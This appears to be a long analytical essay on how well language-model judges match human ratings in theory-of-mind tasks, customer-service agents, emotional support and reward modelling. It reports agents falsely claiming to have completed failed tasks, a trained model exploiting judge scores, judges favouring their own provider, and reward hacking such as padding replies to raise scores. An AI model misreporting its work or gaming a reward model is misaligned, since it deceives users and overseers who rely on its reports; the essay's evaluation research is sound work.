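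This is reasonable evidence that a model can follow what people say they want, though it may slightly overstate the model's accuracy because the annotators saw its answer before deciding whether it was right. *ToMAP* (2025), a study of persuasion, used a stricter design. Human experts read 100 conversations and inferred the listener's final attitude on a five-point scale. The listener was itself a language model, and the experts' answers matched the attitude it had reported in 78% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The same design would work for testing a model judge.

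GPT-4.1 also rated the mediator's "intelligence" in ProMediate, meaning how well each intervention addressed problems such as conflicting beliefs, strong emotions or poor communication. Human and model ratings agreed 90% of the time after Liu and colleagues grouped them into low, medium and high. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most ratings probably fell in the high group. The judge's average scores in the main experiments were between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5, and human ratings were about half a point higher than the model's.

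The intelligence ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether the parties moved closer to agreement after an intervention. Liu and colleagues suggest that stubborn parties reject good suggestions, and that a skilled mediator sometimes brings disagreements into the open before resolving them. Both explanations are plausible, and MindGames shows why results don't always reflect quality. But the correlation would also be near zero if the judge's scores did not measure the quality of mediation.

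### Direct comparisons on intentions and beliefs

Very few studies compare a judge's scores for intentions or beliefs with people's scores. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026), a study that trained a small model to predict the next line of a conversation, includes one such comparison in an appendix. The researchers compared several judges with human ratings of 50 samples before using a judge to score predictions during training. The best judge was Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.34 on intentionality and 0.35 on style, but above 0.5 on similarity of meaning and completeness of information. The researchers therefore left intentionality and style out of the training reward, although the trained model still learned to exploit the two scores they kept.

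The difference is consistent with intentions being harder to judge than information, but it is weak evidence. With 50 samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.57 for a correlation of 0.34, and from about 0.26 to 0.68 for a correlation of 0.5. The appendix does not report how well people agreed with one another on each quality. The judge did no better on style, which is visible in the text, than on intentionality, so the low score for intentionality may not be due to intentions being hidden. When judging completeness, the judge could compare each prediction with what the person had said, so the task was partly to match two texts.

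*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. Language models played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Each player was told to be greedy, fair or selfless. Before acting, it wrote out its reasoning about its own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Three of the paper's authors and GPT-4o then judged 162 samples on whether the proposal or response followed from the player's reasoning, and whether the reasoning fitted the player's assigned character.

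GPT-4o's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.52 on whether proposals followed from the reasoning, but at only 0.03 on whether a responder's reasoning fitted its character. Yadav and colleagues found that GPT-4o often based its verdict on the player's final decision. If the decision followed the rules of the game, GPT-4o tended to pass reasoning that people had marked down as incoherent.

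The human raters also found the character question difficult. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.77 and 0.75 on the two questions about actions, but only 0.26 and 0.38 on the questions about character. This disagreement does not fully explain the correlation of 0.03. If the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.3 and the judge's were perfectly consistent, the usual correction for unreliability would raise the correlation to about 0.05. The sample is small, so the true correlation could be somewhat higher.

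GPT-4o is an old model, and its task in this study was unusual. It was given the players' full written reasoning, which a judge of ordinary conversation would have to infer. "Belief" here means a player's character rather than what the player knows. Average scores from GPT-4o and the human raters differed most for players that had reasoned only about the other player's mind, which is the kind of reasoning a planning score should assess.

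## Customer service: satisfied readers and failed tasks

It is easier to check whether an airline's agent issued a refund than whether a persuader understood a listener, because a refund appears in the company's database. Customer service therefore offers a clear test of whether judges can tell a completed task from a pleasant conversation. The most thorough test so far is *GAUGE*, which researchers at Amazon published in September 2026.

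### The agents, the raters and the two rubrics

Companies often test a new version of an agent by having one language model play the customers and another grade the transcripts. They then release whichever version scores higher. To check this procedure, the Amazon researchers ran 14 models from six providers, each at two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). This gave them 25 usable configurations and about 3,700 transcripts.

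The requests came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks. A program decides whether the agent succeeded, mainly by comparing the final database with the state the task requires. In retail tasks, a language model also checks some of what the agent said, but that check changed the result in only 4.5% of the cases where it applied.

Model judges graded the transcripts with two rubrics. In one, which I will call the supervisor rubric, the judge plays an operations supervisor. It sees the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent sends to the company's systems, and it scores compliance with company policy first and resolution of the request second. In the other, the shopper rubric, the judge plays an ordinary customer, sees only the conversation, and rates how it felt.

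The three human raters scored their 150 transcripts from 1 to 7. They saw only the conversation and had instructions to rate the feeling of being served, not the mechanics. Their transcripts came from a separate set in which one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran in 12 configurations. The researchers had deliberately impaired four of these, for example by ending conversations after a few steps. The simulated customers had six personalities, from courteous to rude.

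### Satisfying conversations that failed

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reproduced the human satisfaction ratings closely (0.85 and 0.83), but those ratings were no guide to success. The raters gave 40 of the 150 conversations at least 5 out of 7, and 23 of the 40 (57.5%) had failed. Among all 150 conversations, 86 (57.3%) had failed. The relative risk compares the two rates:

Relative risk = failure rate among highly rated conversations / failure rate among all conversations

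The ratio here is 57.5/57.3, or 1.00, so choosing the satisfying conversations was no better than choosing at random. The table shows the same ratio for the model judges, where a high rating is a score of 5 or more.

| Rater | Transcripts | Failed, all | Failed, highly rated | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Panel's 150 | 57.3% | 57.5% | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8, shopper rubric | Panel's 150 | 57.3% | 59.5% | 1.04 |
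| Opus 4.8, supervisor rubric | Panel's 150 | 57.3% | 47.6% | 0.83 |
| Opus 4.8, shopper rubric | Main set of about 3,700 | 40.2% | 32.7% | 0.81 |
| Opus 4.8, supervisor rubric | Main set of about 3,700 | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0.50 |

One of the crippled agents never completed a task because its conversations stopped after six steps, but the raters gave it 4.64 on average, more than they gave seven of the eight working configurations. Each configuration had only about a dozen rated transcripts, so the exact order means little. Most failures in the main set were harder to spot, because 96.5% of them ended normally.

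The human raters' result rests on only 40 highly rated conversations, so the 95% confidence interval around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 71%. The raters were also told to ignore the mechanics, so the result shows that satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of success, not that people can't recognise a failed task. Satisfaction depended partly on the simulated customer's personality. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical customers, but scores under the shopper rubric differed by 1.2 points between the two groups.

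Satisfaction seems to be a weak signal of task success, so *GAUGE* slightly overstates its case in describing satisfaction as carrying "essentially no information about task success". In the main set, conversations that the shopper rubric rated highly failed less often than average, with a relative risk of 0.81. The researchers also reran the crippled and working configurations on retail tasks with two models playing the customer. Of the conversations that the shopper rubric rated as satisfying, 52.9% failed with one simulated customer and 69.8% with the other. The researchers compare these figures with a target of 20%, but the overall failure rates were 68% and 79%, so the relative risks are 0.78 and 0.88.

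The supervisor rubric did much better on the main set, where it halved the failure rate. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half, was 0.73. The shopper rubric's AUC was 0.49, where 0.50 is guessing. Of the 1,460 conversations the supervisor rubric accepted, 1,168 had succeeded. But it rejected nearly half of the roughly 2,200 successful conversations in the whole set, though some may have deserved rejection for breaking company policy.

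### Whether access to evidence explains the difference

The researchers conclude that a judge's reliability is "determined by evidence access, not model capability". Their data only partly support this. The drop from 57.5% to 20.0% is large, but it compares two different sets of transcripts. On the panel's 150 transcripts, the judge using the supervisor rubric had the same access to goals and tool calls, yet 30 of the 63 conversations it accepted had failed (47.6%). The confidence interval is roughly 36% to 60%, which includes the base rate. GPT-5.5 did no better with the same rubric, at 50.9%. How much the extra evidence helps evidently depends on which agents the judge is grading.

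The two rubrics also measure different things, which could explain the difference in their scores without any difference in the evidence. In an example from a separate set of maths tutoring sessions, a tutor works out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then congratulates the student on a total of 165, when the correct total is 330. The human rating was 10 out of 10, but Opus 4.8 gave the session 1 out of 7 under the supervisor rubric. Anyone reading the conversation could have checked the multiplication, so the judge caught the error because its instructions made correctness matter.

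A judge can also overlook evidence it has been given. In one retail task, a customer asks the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, v-neck shirt. The agent reports that it has made both changes, but it left one order unchanged. Using the supervisor rubric, the judge gave this conversation 7 out of 7, even though it could see the tool calls, and only 12 of the 13 were correct. The three people, who saw only the friendly conversation, gave it 5.5.

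Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026), in *SAGE*, ran a better-controlled test by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the evidence the judges saw. They took single turns from existing service dialogues, inserted faults into about half of them, and asked judges whether each turn was acceptable. Some judges saw only the transcript, while others also saw the system's record before and after the turn.

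Seeing the record lowered GPT-4.1's F1 score from 0.923 to 0.834 on a dataset where every fault was a value in the record that the conversation did not support, such as the wrong city. On a second dataset, seeing the record made no difference to GPT-4.1 but raised the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.789 to 0.859. Khoury and colleagues suggest that the larger model began checking whether the record was consistent with itself instead of whether the conversation supported it. That would explain the drop, but they did not test it.

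The record helped more with faults that don't show in the conversation. For example, a customer asks for a table for two and the agent replies sensibly, but the system never saves the number of people. Of 30 such faults, judges that saw only the transcript caught at most 2. A judge that also saw the record caught 7, and GPT-4.1-mini with the record caught 13. A program that used fixed rules and small language models to compare the request with the record item by item caught 17 and wrongly flagged 8% of the faultless turns.

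Two human annotators also saw the record, and they agreed on a failure in only 1 of the 30 cases. They may not have compared the request with the record closely, or may not have thought the omission mattered. The program had an advantage here, because Khoury and colleagues inserted many of the faults with the same kind of rule that the program uses to find them. On all the turns the annotators checked, the program's F1 against their verdicts was 0.825, and the best judge's was 0.904.

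Confident language may be one reason judges overlook the evidence they have. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 transcripts from the same benchmark that the Amazon researchers used. The agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Five judges tried to tell these false claims from real successes under five prompts, and none reached an AUC above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. Confident wording such as "successfully" raised the judges' estimates that the task was complete by 0.27 to 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

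A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but unlike the judges, it had learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark. Advani also identified the false claims partly by their confident wording, so a judge that relies on such wording was bound to do badly on them. The 0.73 in *GAUGE* comes from a newer judge and includes failures that the agent admitted, which are easier to catch. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that judges are worst at detecting the failures that customers are also least likely to notice.

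The other half of the Amazon researchers' conclusion, that capability doesn't matter, is based on four strong judges that ranked the agents similarly. But the choice of judge can matter a good deal even when judges see the same evidence. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, gave five judges the same transcripts of 17 models handling 500 support scenarios, along with the results of automatic checks on tool use. Agreement between pairs of judges on which conversations passed averaged a kappa of only 0.52. GPT-5.4 passed 33.8% of the scenarios according to GPT-5.5 and 58.6% according to Gemma-4-31B.

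Some of that spread comes from the pass mark, which required a conversation to score at least 4 out of 5 on each of two qualities. A judge that is slightly stricter on either one will fail many more conversations. All five judges ranked GPT-5.4 first. The study has no human verdicts to show which pass rate was most accurate. A company that requires half of all conversations to pass would release this agent if it used one judge and hold it back if it used another.

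These experiments support a narrower claim than the one in *GAUGE*. To catch a failure that exists only in the record, a judge needs both the record and a question that directs it there, and even then it may base its verdict on the agent's account. Where a company can write down the required result, a program that checks the database is a better choice than a judge.

### Choosing between two similar agents

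The supervisor rubric ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as their actual success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.93 when a different model played the customers. As in He and colleagues' games, averaging and a wide range of ability (here, success rates from 28% to 87%) make a high correlation easier to reach.

Companies usually compare a new version of an agent with a slightly different old one, rather than an agent that succeeds 28% of the time with one that succeeds 87% of the time. The Amazon researchers therefore looked at every pair of configurations. When the success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, Opus 4.8 ranked the worse agent higher in 2 of 211 pairs (0.9%). When they differed by less, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs (31%). For differences under 5 points, the figure was 45%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

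Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are one such pair. Sonnet succeeded in 81% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 in 77%, but the judge, Opus 4.8, gave Sonnet an average score of 4.96 and GPT-5.4 an average of 5.62. A company relying on those scores would have released GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also rated GPT-5.4 higher.

The judge isn't necessarily wrong every time this happens. Each of those two success rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance, and some of the 31% must come from errors in the reference. The 31% also has a wide confidence interval, from 11.6% to 50.0%. A single mistake does little harm by definition, since the chosen agent's success rate is less than 10 points below the other's. Making many such choices in a row is more dangerous, because a company could release a series of versions that each score slightly higher and complete slightly fewer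 tasks.

Averaging all four judges gave the same error rate as using Opus 4.8 alone, 27 of 87. When the judge could decline to choose between agents whose scores were too close, the error rate fell to 14.8%, but the judge then ranked at most about half of the similar pairs.

A judge may also favour agents from its own provider. Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents more favourably relative to other agents than GPT-5.5 did, by 0.75 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers attribute this to self-preference in Opus. But the calculation only compares the two judges, so the same figure could arise if GPT-5.5 favoured OpenAI's agents or was harsh on Claude's. The 0.75-point difference is larger than the 0.66 points that separated Sonnet 4.6 from GPT-5.4.

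### Facts, benefits and preferences

Success in the database is only part of good service. An agent might also remind a customer about an unfinished booking, which could be useful or irritating. In *ATOD*, Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide whether the context supported each of 190 such unprompted actions, and whether the action benefited the customer. The dialogues were synthetic, with customers pursuing several goals at once. One of the researchers then reviewed the judge's decisions and agreed with 95.3% of those on support and 81.6% of those on benefit. The researcher agreed with 94.0% of all 2,880 decisions in the review, most of which concerned the status of a customer's goals.

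This comparison is unusually direct because the same judge answered both questions about the same actions. It suggests that judges are better at checking whether an action fits the facts than at judging whether the customer would welcome it, which requires some idea of what the customer wants. However, the judge was compared with only one reviewer, who could see its answers, so the reference is weak. A second reviewer might also have disagreed with the first more often about benefit than about support. Agreement on support could be high partly by chance if nearly all the actions had support. Zhang and colleagues advise interpreting the benefit score cautiously.

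People often disagree about which conversation a customer would prefer. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), booking agents either ignored the simulated customer's personality or adapted to it. Two people and two model judges compared 175 pairs of conversations and chose the one from each pair that the customer would find more satisfying, without considering task success. The people agreed with each other 47.4% of the time, and the model judges agreed with them 59.0% of the time.

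Judges can agree with people more often than people agree with each other if the judges' choices are close to the typical opinion and individual raters vary around it. The figures therefore don't show that the judges understood customers better than people did. The judges also called fewer ties. People rated 22% of the pairs about equal, compared with 0.6% for one judge and 7.4% for the other. With ties excluded, agreement rose to 76.3% between judges and people and to 65.1% between people. A judge that almost always names a winner will make small differences between two agents look more certain than they seem to people.

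In the same study, the judges preferred agents that adapted to the customer's personality, by 57% to 39% when the agent knew the personality and by 60% to 35% when it had to respond to cues in the conversation. But these agents made more unsupported claims. The same two judges gave them average truthfulness scores of 4.54 and 4.61 out of 5, compared with 4.71 for agents that did not adapt. The drop is small, but a developer who measured only satisfaction would not have seen it.

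### Judge scores and purchases

Businesses often also care about whether the customer buys. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judge scores with sales at a Chinese matchmaking platform, where parents pay for help finding partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human sales agents on seven qualities. Twenty-five of the conversations had ended in a purchase.

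| Quality | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing (when to advance and when to wait) | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.018 |
| Weighted total of all seven qualities | 0.272 |

The two qualities most strongly correlated with sales both involve planning, since the agent has to learn what the parent wants and notice when the parent is ready. Only these two correlations remained significant after correcting for testing seven qualities. The weighted total had a weaker correlation than either because it gave most of its weight to qualities with weaker links to sales. Chen and colleagues raised its correlation to 0.351 by giving more weight to pacing and none to memory, although they had partly chosen those weights after seeing which qualities correlated with sales.

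The study doesn't establish that empathy matters less than finding out what the customer needs. With 60 conversations, the 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.08 to 0.41 for empathy and 0.13 to 0.57 for need-finding, so the two overlap considerably. The study also has no human scores for the same conversations, so a low correlation could mean that empathy doesn't help sell memberships or that the judge measured it badly.

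The scores may also reflect the customer rather than the agent. A parent who already wants to buy will answer questions readily and rarely object, which makes the agent's pacing look good. The judge read whole conversations, so it may sometimes have seen the parent agree to pay, much as the judge in He and colleagues' games could see who had won. Chen and colleagues therefore describe an association and don't claim that the scores predict sales. To test whether they do, the judge would have to score only the part of each conversation before the customer's decision.

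An earlier pilot with 14 conversations gave a misleading result because it mixed human and AI agents. Conversations without a sale had the higher average quality score, 2.70 compared with 2.48. The AI agents scored well on memory but sold nothing, while the human conversations came from completed transactions. In the larger study, which included only human agents, the conversations that led to a sale had the higher average.

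A purchase doesn't prove good service, either. In a sample of successful sales conversations from the platform, half of the customers lost trust after paying, and 43% mentioned a refund. A judge whose scores matched sales perfectly would still have rated those conversations highly.

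## Checking judges against the people who took part

A company can check its database to see whether a refund went through, whatever the customer thought of the conversation, but no comparable record shows whether emotional support worked. If a reply comforted someone but an expert calls it superficial, it isn't obvious which of them a model judge should agree with. Syed and Iftikhar (2024) noted that researchers had done little to check computational measures of empathy against users' own perceptions. Several newer studies allow a partial check.

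### Support seekers, crowdworkers and experts

The Perceived Empathy dataset includes ratings from the people who described a difficult situation and received a reply. Kumar and colleagues compared these ratings with those of crowdworkers and experts on six of the dataset's nine questions. The median weighted kappa with the original participants' ratings was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts.

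Kumar and colleagues suggest that inflated ratings may explain this. Support seekers may not want to seem ungrateful to a stranger who tried to help, and crowdworkers may be generous for similar reasons. The two groups' ratings would then look alike without reflecting a shared view of quality.

That can only be part of the explanation. Two groups that gave high scores at random would have a kappa of about 0, so the 0.33 means the actual groups agreed somewhat on which replies were better.

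Inflation could still explain the experts' low figure, since kappa falls when one rater is consistently stricter. For two raters whose scores are equally spread out:

Weighted kappa = correlation / (1 + d²/2)

Here d is the gap between the raters' averages in standard deviations. If the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the seekers' scores, the experts' average would have to be two standard deviations below the seekers' to bring kappa down to 0.11. That is a very large gap on a seven-point scale, so the experts probably also disagreed with the seekers about which replies were better.

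Alternatively, the experts may have assessed how skilfully a reply followed the principles of good support, while the seekers reported how it felt. Kumar and colleagues defend the use of experts by pointing out that most people write only moderately empathic messages by the standards of the research, and so may not recognise better ones. This is a reasonable argument for letting experts judge skill. But most of the dataset's questions are about how far a reply would make the other person feel understood, accepted or cared for, and the other person's answer is the natural reference for those.

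On the six questions about the other person's feelings, Gemini's ratings matched the experts' (kappa 0.45 to 0.63) much more closely than the crowdworkers' (0.06 to 0.13). The main results don't compare Gemini with the seekers, but its ratings may well have matched theirs as poorly as the experts' did. If so, a developer could validate a judge against experts, get good figures, and learn little about how users feel. The evidence is limited, because each question covers only 50 conversations and the six questions overlap heavily in meaning.

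A judge that sees only the text could not match recipients' ratings perfectly. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* describes nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic. Self-reports about messages from people may therefore be a poor reference for checking a judge that rates chatbots.

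### Strangers rating their own conversations

A much larger set of self-reports comes from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded conversations between strangers who were told to talk for at least 25 minutes. Afterwards, they answered survey questions about how much they had enjoyed the conversation and how well it had gone. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) combined these answers into a success score for 1,636 of the conversations. The score covers more than emotional support.

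Four fairly small open models judged the conversations from audio or transcripts. They either scored each conversation from 0 to 10 or chose the more successful of two. In the table, each clear pair contains one of the 91 most successful conversations and one of the 35 least successful. The two conversations in each harder pair differ by more than 0.1 on the 0-to-1 success score.

| Judge | Correlation with self-reports | Clear pairs: scored separately | Clear pairs: compared directly | Harder pairs: scored separately | Harder pairs: compared directly |
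|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal, audio | 0.32 | 93.6% | 50.0% | 66.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 0.28 | 90.3% | 91.0% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript | 0.24 | 94.3% | 55.0% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, transcript | 0.24 | 71.4% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| Always choosing the longer transcript | Not reported | 83.2% | 83.2% | 61.3% | 61.3% |

The 94% on clear pairs is less impressive given that a rule based only on length scored 83%. People who are enjoying a conversation probably keep talking, so a judge could do fairly well without recognising how either person felt. On the harder pairs, the best judge beat the length rule by only five points. The table also slightly overstates how well the judges did, because it shows each model's score with its best prompt.

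Comparing two conversations directly gave no clear advantage. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. Since each clear pair appeared in both orders, this bias pulled their accuracy towards 50%. Two half-hour conversations are also too long for some models to process at once.

Scores from different judges are hard to compare, because one model's 7 may mean the same as another's 5. Züfle and colleagues therefore selected 32 conversations to calibrate new judges. A new judge scores these, and a formula shifts and rescales all its scores so that their average and standard deviation match those of the self-reports. This reduced the average distance between the judges' score distributions and the human distribution from 0.69 to 0.48.

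Calibration leaves the order of the conversations unchanged, so a judge that ranks them badly still does so afterwards. It can even make individual scores less accurate. If the judge's scores and the self-reports have the same average and the same standard deviation, σ, then:

Average squared error = 2σ² × (1 − correlation)

With a correlation of 0.3, the error is 1.4σ², whereas giving every conversation the average score would produce an error of σ². A calibrated judge beats the average score only if its correlation with the self-reports is above 0.5, and none of these judges came close to that.

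Züfle and colleagues also tested the judges on 200 spoken conversations in which a caller booked or changed a flight with a human agent or one of four AI systems. The reference was the majority view of up to six raters rather than a self-report. Individual raters agreed with the others 84.2% of the time on which agent handled the task better, while the best judge reached 64.7%. Choosing the shorter conversation was right 65.0% of the time. Longer conversations therefore tended to be the better ones when strangers chatted but the worse ones when someone was booking a flight, so a judge that relies on length could look good on one dataset and fail on the other.

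Calibration cut the average distance between the judges' scores for these calls by 64% to 80%, but it did not make the judges any better at telling which call had gone well.

### Feelings that people keep to themselves

Sometimes a transcript contains little evidence of how a participant felt. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five AI interviewers question 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, or the use of AI at work. Afterwards the participants rated their comfort from 1 to 4 and their overall experience from 1 to 5. The researchers then ran the same interviewers with simulated participants, and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated comfort and experience from the simulated transcripts.

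The study compares averages for 15 combinations of interviewer and topic. The judge's estimates correlated with people's own ratings at 0.60 for comfort (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.85) and 0.67 for experience (0.25 to 0.88). The study's other ten measures, such as the coherence of the questions, had correlations between 0.74 and 1.00.

These results don't establish that comfort is harder to judge than coherence. Gemini scored coherence in both the human and the simulated interviews, so that correlation compares Gemini's scores with each other. Only comfort and experience used the participants' own ratings. The simulation also adds errors, and the correlation for comfort ranged from 0.37 to 0.96 depending on which of seven models simulated the participants.

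The transcripts are more informative than these correlations. Frustration was often easy to see, as when one person complained that the interviewer had asked the same question six times. Discomfort with sensitive topics was less visible, because people often flagged a question through the interface or left a note in the survey afterwards instead of telling the interviewer. Even an excellent judge would miss discomfort that a person kept out of the conversation. Simulated participants expressed discomfort more directly, with remarks like "I don't really want to get into it."

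### Mood before and after a conversation

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected first-person reports throughout each conversation. Eleven people had 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics such as debt, friendship and breakups. Before and after each conversation, they rated 20 mood words, including "inspired" and "ashamed", from 1 to 7. They also marked where their mood changed. For each reply, they answered yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot had done and what they would have preferred it to do.

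Eleven other models then read the conversations and predicted the participants' answers. They were right 83% to 86% of the time about what a reply had done and 77% to 83% of the time about what the participant wanted. Every model did worse on the second task. Even the 77% may overstate the models' ability, because some answers are easy to guess. For example, few people want a chatbot to repeat advice it has already given. When the models predicted which of two versions of a reply the participant preferred, they were right 45% to 65% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%.

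The models had the most difficulty identifying emotions in conversations where the mood questionnaires showed that the participant's mood had worsened. On a measure that gives partial credit for similar emotions, they scored 0.195 in the 40 conversations where negative mood rose by at least five points without a similar rise in positive mood, compared with 0.286 in the 71 where mood improved. This weakness is worrying in a judge of emotional support, because support may have gone wrong in the conversations where mood worsened.

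However, a worse mood doesn't prove the chatbot did badly. Talking about debt can upset someone even if every reply is thoughtful, and the study has no comparison group that discussed the same topic with someone else. The questionnaires are a better test of whether a model can recognise someone's feelings than of whether a chatbot helped. The sample is also narrow, since three of the eleven participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations.

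Participants' self-reports are also noisy. In a pilot with seven of the conversations, three people predicted participants' answers from the transcripts. One of them turned out to have been the participant in one conversation, and weeks later matched only about 80% of their own yes-or-no preferences and 60% of their own choices between replies. Overall, the three annotators correctly predicted 74% to 81% of yes-or-no preferences and 50% to 72% of choices between replies, close to the models' range. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from preferences that nobody could reliably infer from the transcripts.

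### Endorsement that lay readers miss

Recipients may also miss things that matter in a reply. To explore this, Chi and colleagues asked 94 adults in the United States to rate 90 of GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts. Each person read one post and three replies, which the model had written one with no assigned role, one as a friend and one as a therapist. The raters had not written the posts, so the study shows what outsiders notice, not how the replies would feel to someone in distress.

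The readers looked for nine behaviours, which Chi and colleagues grouped into soothing the person, reframing events and endorsing the person's view. In the table, "instances found" is how often a majority of lay readers marked a behaviour when both clinically trained raters marked it. "Absences recognised" is how often a majority of lay readers agreed that a behaviour was absent when both trained raters considered it absent.

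| Behaviour | Agreement between lay readers (ICC) | Instances found | Absences recognised | Lay average and trained raters (kappa) | Model judges and trained raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.29 | 86% | 59% | 0.53 | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.27 | 67% | 80% | 0.51 | 0.65 and 0.71 |
| Endorsing | 0.08 | 60% | 86% | 0.41 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

The lay readers found 18 of 30 instances of endorsement (60%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%, so these figures don't show that endorsement is harder to spot than reframing. The readers' very low agreement with one another is better evidence that they found endorsement difficult to spot. The 30 instances should also have been relatively clear, because both trained raters had marked them.

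Lay readers rated the friend's and the therapist's replies almost equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. In the full set of about 9,000 replies, the model judges found that the friend endorsed people's views more and reframed them less. Chi and colleagues conclude that ratings based on preference miss differences like these. That seems right, but the difference in endorsement was only about 0.3 standard deviations, which even observant readers might not consider important enough to change a helpfulness score.

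### Whose verdict should count

One view is that the goal of emotional support is to affect how the recipient feels. People who write to a friend after an awful week usually want to feel understood, and they know better than anyone whether they do. On this view, expert principles matter only if they predict how recipients feel, and in the Perceived Empathy data the experts' ratings barely predicted that. The experts' standard may also be too uniform, because people differ in whether they want advice or someone to listen.

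To validate a judge on this view, researchers need the recipients' own ratings. They should ask some recipients the same questions twice, because a judge can't be expected to match answers that change when people are asked again. They should also record whether each recipient believed a person or a chatbot was replying, and check that the judge does better than a simple rule based on length.

The opposing view is that a reply can please someone and still do harm. Suppose Sam had told Leila that she was right not to approach her supervisor, who would only resent another request. Leila might have felt supported but also become more certain that her supervisor would resent her asking, which could be false. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a related worry among researchers that always-agreeable support from AI could weaken human connection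 if it replaces real relationships.

On this view, a judge has to agree with trained raters about whether a reply shows specific behaviours, such as endorsing an interpretation that may be wrong. The test should include many replies that recipients liked but trained raters considered harmful, because otherwise a judge could pass by predicting which replies people like.

Both positions have gaps in their evidence. Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to people after they read a reply, and they acknowledge that endorsement can be appropriate, such as when someone really has been treated unfairly. The experts' beliefs about what helps therefore need testing too. But a rating given straight after a conversation can't reflect consequences that come later. Asking people some weeks later whether they still think the reply helped, and what they did as a result, could help with both problems.

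Much of the disagreement goes away if the judge is given a specific enough question. If the question is how understood someone felt, researchers should check the answer with that person. If the question is whether a reply endorsed a doubtful interpretation, trained raters are the better reference. A single score for "empathy" doesn't specify which reference to use, so a developer could validate the judge against experts and then present its scores as a measure of how users feel.

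## Reward models and training for empathy

Once developers train a chatbot on a judge's scores, it matters more whose verdict counts, because the chatbot learns whatever earns a high score. The judge is often a reward model, though some developers prompt an ordinary language model instead.

### How pairs of replies become scores

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the model's scores for two replies, s_A and s_B, into a predicted preference:

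P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose Sam's message to Leila scores 1.5, and a message that only states the new deadline scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, that people prefer Sam's message. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the message people chose. It is 0.31 if they chose Sam's message and 1.31 if they chose the other one. An algorithm adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over thousands of pairs.

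The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as any other pair with the same difference. A score from such a model therefore means little by itself and makes a poor pass mark.

A reward model learns to favour whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rest, including things its developers never meant to reward. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write empathetic and unempathetic versions of an assistant's replies for some of their pairs. For distressing topics, including cancer diagnoses, the instructions for the empathetic version suggested telling users that "the situation is not as bad as they think". A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favour false reassurance.

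### Why small errors grow in training

Developers commonly use a reward model's scores in reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the chatbot's replies can become very different from those on which anyone checked the reward model.

Suppose a reward model wrongly adds 0.01 points for every word. If it ranks replies of 60 to 80 words, the error changes the gap between two scores by at most 0.2, which matters only when the replies are almost equally good. But a chatbot in training can write 800 words and score 7.2 points higher than it would with 80. Researchers call it reward hacking when a chatbot's score rises because its replies exploit an error in the reward model.

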